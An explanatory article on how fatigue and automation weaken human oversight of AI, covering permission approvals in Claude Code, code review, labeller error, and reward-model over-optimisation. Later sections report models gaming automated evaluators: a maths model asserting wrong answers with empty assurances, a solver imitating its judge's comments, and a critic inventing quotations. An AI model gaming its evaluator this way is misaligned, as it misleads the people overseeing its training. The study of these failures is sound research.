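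Doctors may ignore alerts because they have too much information to process, or because seeing the same alert too many times has desensitised them to it. A hospital could reduce the overload by cutting any alerts, but it would reduce desensitisation only by cutting repeated ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

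*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who got fewer than ten. But busy wards may differ from quieter ones in other ways, and the nurses' vigilance was self-reported. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts out of habit. One said, "you just click through them automatically". Some had broken the habit when they changed roles or made a mistake.

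A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, however. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 and someone who clicks without reading approves 100. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave a figure of 97%. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

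Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the program replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

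Fading attention or growing habit could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though the early and late figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who had just started approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so long sessions can't explain most of the failure. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of approving requests, or cared less because the work was not their own. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

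Many users had already found ways to avoid the questions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users more often let Claude act without asking for approval, but they don't necessarily supervise it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Part of the rise may occur simply because users who no longer get approval requests have to interrupt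 to object. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions caught the actions that mattered.

### Reviewers whose workload doubled

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

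| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed comments, and most of the extra work got a quick approval.

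This doesn't show that the reviewers were tired. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, and late in the study the company deliberately let some changes skip human review. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same author in the same month. Those written with AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving AI code without checking it.

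The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't account for unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. The pattern may also extend beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change, which suggests less attention, though wordier code would also lower that figure.

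### When less feedback is good teaching

People who train an agent in real time often give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they are tired or because they have less to correct. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that trainers judge an action partly by what the learner usually does.

In one study, people online trained a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. They rated each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). In the first two rounds, depending on the group, the dog walked through the forbidden squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour. On average, people praised the first step of that round only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior. Those whose dog had walked through the forbidden squares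 gave it an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the learner's average choice:

advantage = value of the action − average value under the current policy

Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one is worth 0. If the agent chooses the good action 20% of the time, its average is 2, and the good action's advantage over that average is 8. At 90%, the advantage is 1, and at 100% it is 0. A trainer whose praise follows the advantage will gradually stop praising the agent as it improves, even if the trainer isn't tired.

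Their learning method, COACH, uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so silence leaves the policy unchanged. TAMER, the earlier button-press method, assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the current policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case where an agent trained that way unlearned a behaviour as praise tapered off. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can also learn poorly from three plausible kinds of feedback, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

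The dog experiment measured whether feedback was positive or negative, not how often people gave it, so it doesn't show how much of the usual decline in feedback comes from trainers responding to the agent's progress and how much comes from fatigue. A researcher could test this by making a trained agent behave worse late in a session. Trainers who had cut back because the agent was doing well should start giving more feedback again, while tired trainers might not. In ordinary RLHF, the developer decides how many questions to ask, so fatigue would reduce the quality of the answers rather than their number.

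### The cost of tired labels

Suppose a labeller picks the worse of two outputs with probability e, and errors are independent. If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, the expected average is 1 − 2e, and the random variation in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. To keep the signal equally clear as e rises, the number of labels must grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

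| Error rate | 1/(1 − 2e)² | Labels needed, compared with a 25% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 25.0 | 6.3 |

A 25% error rate is a plausible starting point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project whose researchers worked closely with their labellers but agreed with them only 77% of the time, although some of the disagreement was probably reasonable difference of opinion. The rise to 35% is a hypothetical effect of fatigue. It would increase the labels needed for a job from 20,000 to about 56,000, adding about $36,000 at Lambert's low estimate of $1 per label. A method that halves the number of labels would lose its advantage if its harder questions raised the error rate from 25% to 32%.

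The formula assumes that errors cancel out, but tired people may all make the same ones. If tired labellers tend to pick whichever answer appears first, the developer can randomise the order so that the habit adds only random noise. But if they tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will learn to favour length, and more labels from equally tired people will reinforce that bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about labellers who share stressful conditions.

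### Fewer but longer interruptions

Switching between tasks is the easiest of the three problems to quantify. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the forerunner of their ThriftyDAgger, measures a supervisor's burden as the time spent switching control plus the time spent acting. A supervisor who takes over ten times, for two actions each time, switches control 20 times. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden equals 120 actions. Taking over twice, for ten actions each time, requires only four switches and reduces the burden to 40 actions.

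An earlier method, SafeDAgger, asks the person for help when the predicted difference between the robot's action and the person's rises above a threshold, and returns control to the robot as soon as the difference falls below that threshold. LazyDAgger, like ThriftyDAgger, has a stricter test for returning control to the robot than for asking for help. During training, it also adds small random changes to the person's actions so that the robot encounters more of the situations it handles poorly.

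LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger were compared on three simulated walking and running robots, with a program acting as the supervisor. LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches of control between robot and supervisor, and the robots it trained performed at least as well on their own. In two of the three tasks, it reduced the supervisor's total burden only if a switch took longer than about four actions in one and eight in the other.

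A person supervised a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with ten attempts under each method.

| Measure | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the person | 34 | 43 |

The difference in success is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). LazyDAgger also saves the person time here, unless a switch is much quicker than a single action. But the robot was not learning during these attempts, so the table shows only how well it did with help. Hoque and colleagues didn't measure whether the person was less tired or made better decisions.

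The same arithmetic suggests that labellers could save time by judging five pairs of answers to one long prompt in a row, because they would have to read the prompt only once. The five labels would be less varied than labels on five different prompts, so a developer would have to test whether the time saved makes up for the lost variety.

### Breaks, planted checks and batches

Breaks have the best experimental support, at least for attention. In one vigilance experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Paid breaks could also make financial sense. Suppose someone gives 100 labels an hour, with an error rate of 25% in the first hour and 35% in the second. By the formula above, each second-hour label is worth 36% as much as a first-hour label, so two hours of work are worth about 136 first-hour labels. If half an hour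 of paid rest kept the error rate at 25%, the remaining 90 minutes would produce 150 labels of first-hour quality.

Shorter sessions would improve routine approval much less. If every tester in the Claude Code study had performed like those early in a session, the share refusing the dangerous command would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Tiredness also doesn't explain every wrong approval, since the outputs of RLHF-trained models have misled evaluators who used all the time they had.

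When real problems are rare, an organisation can mix in requests that it knows are bad, then tell people which ones they missed. Vigilance research supports both steps. When experimenters increased the share of targets from 2% to 36%, people caught more of them but also gave more false alarms, and feedback can reduce the decline in performance over a session. Missing a planted request might also break the habit of clicking through, as a real mistake did for some of the hospital staff, but without harming a patient. However, each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one planted command, so the study measured how often people miss danger and couldn't show whether regular plants make them more careful.

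An agent can also batch its requests, such as by asking once about a whole plan instead of about each command. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder about them, but a plan also gives users more to object to, and many rejections may concern taste rather than safety. Hospitals have tried a related idea, tiered alerts, which treat serious warnings differently from minor ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that such schemes have proved feasible only in single-site studies. An agent can't batch a question if its next step depends on the answer, and a person may overlook one dangerous command in a long list as easily as in a long session.

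## How often must people check an automated evaluator?

People can judge only a small share of a model's outputs carefully, so automated evaluators supply most of the feedback in training. Some evaluators are reward models, and others are general language models instructed to judge outputs. Using the second kind is called AI feedback, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Fatigue doesn't affect either kind, but both have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training. Developers therefore have to decide how much training to allow before people check the evaluator again.

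### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a reward model stays useful. Paying people for enough judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, used as the measure of true quality, rose at first and then fell, a decline called over-optimisation.

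The simplest way to optimise for a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues tracked how far this moves the output from the starting model's usual responses. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality follows

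quality = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The slope of this curve is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 (invented values). The peak is then at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
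| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses requires about 400 times as many responses as choosing from 147 and gives a worse result. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

The decline probably comes from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra words stop helping. A developer can't simply calculate the peak in advance, because fitting a and b requires true quality scores, which in practice have to come from people.

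For reinforcement learning, the curve is d(a − b·log d), with different constants. It also uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling before quality peaks, so a safe limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their evaluator deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What later studies changed

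*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results.

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but not by a clear rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M labels and a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

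√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer who stops with K well below log M wastes some of the labels, and one who raises K well above log M risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of labels adds only about 0.7 to log M, so it justifies little extra optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in labels would raise it by only about 40%. The results fitted this slow growth much better than growth proportional to M or √M, though they barely distinguished √log M from log M. The theory applies to pairs chosen before anyone knows which responses are good, so it doesn't predict how much a developer would gain by spreading the same labels over training and collecting each batch on the newest responses.

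An evaluator also doesn't always need updating. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), agents trained with a frozen reward model did as well as agents trained on the true reward in five of seven simulated tasks, but failed badly where the reward model contained errors. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), corrected reward functions mostly worked for policies trained from scratch, but one for monitoring blood glucose gave worse results when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A check seems to stay valid for a certain amount of optimisation rather than a certain number of days.

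### Weekly updates and repeated rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early schedule at Anthropic for updating reward models with new human feedback. About once a week, the researchers had crowdworkers choose between responses from their newest models, added these choices to the earlier ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They expected the new choices to help most among high-scoring responses, where the reward models had little data and were least reliable.

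A controlled comparison supported this. One policy learned from about 44,000 choices between early models' responses. Another learned from the same number of choices, split equally among responses from early models, models using best-of-n sampling, and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment shows that labels on better responses help, but it did not compare weekly updates with any other interval.

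Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. The models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. A developer could bring people back when such a gap appears. The check would not reveal a mistake that both halves of the data share, such as a general preference for confident answers.

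The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of what more refreshes add. Suppose a developer covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

quality = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The refreshes add b·d·log k. With b = 0.1 and d = 10 (again, invented values), two rounds add 0.7, four add 1.4 and eight add 2.1, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds another 0.7. Gao and colleagues assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and noted that the result cannot hold when rounds become very short.

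Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several versions of RLHF over four rounds, using small models and a larger reward model as the labeller. After one round, the quality score collapsed when the policy moved far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at that distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

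What the developer carried over between rounds mattered a great deal:

- Training each reward model on all the choices so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round.
- Averaging the old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one, although combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.
- Restarting the policy from the original model each time was safest. A policy that continued from its previous version over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover.

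Keeping all the choices probably helps largely because it gives the reward model more data, four times as much in the fourth round as in the first. The advice to restart the policy may also depend on how long each round lasts. Asghari and colleagues got their best results from a policy that never restarted, but they updated its reward model after every 64 choices. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps between updates, which gave it much more time to learn to exploit the reward model.

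Other methods update the evaluator only when it seems to be failing. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model, the Hacker, to exploit a reward model and another, the Auditor, to detect the exploits. The Auditor is updated at fixed intervals at first, and later only when it becomes too confident that the Hacker's recent outputs are genuine. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the policy's outputs, describes new exploits and adds penalties for them without pausing training.

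These methods find some problems faster than people could, but the program that looks for tricks can have blind spots too. In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator updated together may settle on a form of reward hacking that the evaluator no longer detects. They conclude that developers still need preference data from people outside this loop.

### A model that graded itself

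Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested what happens when people supply no judgments. In their method, RLME, a model solves a problem and an evaluator answers a general question about the solution, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to "yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69. The model writes six solutions to each problem, and training favours those that score above the average of the six.

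In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, graded its own solutions to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as in a comparison run graded with the true answers. A frozen copy of the model evaluated solutions about as well as the version that changed during training.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". One problem asked how much more Danny had to spend to reach an $18 minimum for free delivery. His order came to $15, so he needed $3 more. The model gave 12 as its answer before doing any working, wrote that the order came to $18, and then calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

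Adding three other models as evaluators and averaging the four rewards made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators would accept. Stopping early would have avoided the collapse, but a developer needs the correct answers to know when accuracy has peaked.

The remedy that worked was showing the evaluator the correct answers to a few problems. Accuracy stayed stable when it had answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. Each update used 96 problems, so 1% is about one checked problem per update.

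Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward may be one reason so few answers were enough, though Rentschler and Roberts did not test this. Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for an honest solution and 0.99 for a wrong solution that uses a trick. Over 99 unchecked problems, the trick gains 99 × log(0.99/0.95), or about 4.1. On one checked problem, the evaluator can detect the wrong answer and might give "yes" a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2, when a correct solution would have earned nearly 0. The trick therefore loses overall. If the reward were the probability itself, the trick would gain about 4 on the unchecked problems and lose at most 1 on the checked one.

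### How many true answers do other methods need?

Other experiments confirm that models need some outside answers, but in several they needed far more than 1%. In these studies, the model often supplies its own labels by majority vote. It answers a problem many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training makes it even more common.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that replacing true answers entirely with rewards of this kind led to collapse in most settings. In science, one model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to give the same output every time. Only models specialised in mathematics kept learning from majority votes. To prevent a similar loop, AERO's designers did not train the reward model on its own labels.

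The choice of problems to check can also matter. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) supplied true answers for some of the problems that the majority vote got wrong. When they picked those problems at random, training still collapsed. Training worked best when they picked the problems where the true answer would change the training signal most. Identifying those problems requires already knowing the answers, so they trained a small program to predict which ones they were. With true answers to 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat training on majority votes alone.

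Simply adding unlabelled problems to labelled ones may help very little. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added 3,000 maths problems without answers to 1,000 with answers. Rewarding the model for being confident on the new problems raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The gain rose to 3.2 points when they used an unlabelled problem only if the model's progress on it resembled its progress on the labelled ones. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the model did better than one trained on 45,000 labelled problems. It used far fewer labels, although a quarter of its problems still had true answers.

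These methods differ from RLME in many ways, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. For example, a majority vote gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. A true answer therefore can't produce the very large penalty that may have made rare checks effective in RLME.

### Would 1% be enough without an answer key?

Rentschler and Roberts call for periodic audits by people or automatic verifiers in high-stakes uses, but they tested the 1% figure only on grade-school maths. Their experiment outside maths used reading questions and combined RLME with reference answers to every training question. The model became better at following the text it was given, but the experiment doesn't show that a few checks are enough for open-ended work.

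Without an answer key, people have to supply the checks, and they make mistakes. In the earlier example, the trick gained 4.1 on unchecked problems and lost 9.2 on the checked one. If a person approved the wrong solution half the time, and the evaluator accepted that verdict, the average loss would fall to 4.6. With an error rate above about 56%, the trick would gain more than it lost on average. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people approved a larger share of wrong answers than that after RLHF. More checks of the same quality would cost more and might still not remove the incentive to use the trick.

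The model must also be unable to tell which outputs people will check. In RLME, only the evaluator saw the true answers, so checked and unchecked problems looked the same to the model. A developer who has answer keys for maths but not for career advice might check only the maths. The model could then learn to be accurate in maths but only persuasive in its advice. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a hint of this problem. Combining an AI judge with verified answers usually prevented collapse, but reward hacking occasionally continued on the unlabelled problems even when the labelled ones gave reasonable feedback. People should therefore check a random sample of the work that has no answer key, even though it is the most expensive to check.

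Random checks can still miss a rare trick, because an automated evaluator can reward it many times before a person sees it. Grade-school problems are so similar that the same trick works on nearly all of them, which makes it common and easy to catch. A general assistant does many kinds of work, and a trick may succeed in only one of them.

A developer could start with a much higher rate, such as 10%, and lower it only if a separate set of careful human judgments shows that quality has not dropped. Even at 1%, a million outputs would need 10,000 checks, which would cost $10,000 at Lambert's low price for a simple preference label and far more if each check took an expert an hour.

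### Adding a critic

Developers can also help a weak evaluator instead of checking it more often. In debate training, one model proposes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) tested this on hard competition-style maths problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

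The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress and to train a comparison model.

| Source of feedback | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the true answers, a modest gain of two percentage points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, both held up for much longer. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a late human check does less harm if the method keeps accuracy near its peak.

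The solver trained without a critic learned to write comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the solver still took shortcuts but did not learn to write these imitations.

Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the debates stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training alone wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak, and tests between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that both had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training.

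The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped this judge, but the solver's replies became more aggressive.

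Two simpler remedies failed. Reward hacking began sooner when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it evaluated one at a time. A critic that did not train along with the solver worked no better than having no critic.

Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the critics. In mathematics, people can detect this with an answer key. For a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, they would have to read some of the debates and check the critic's claims against the original work.
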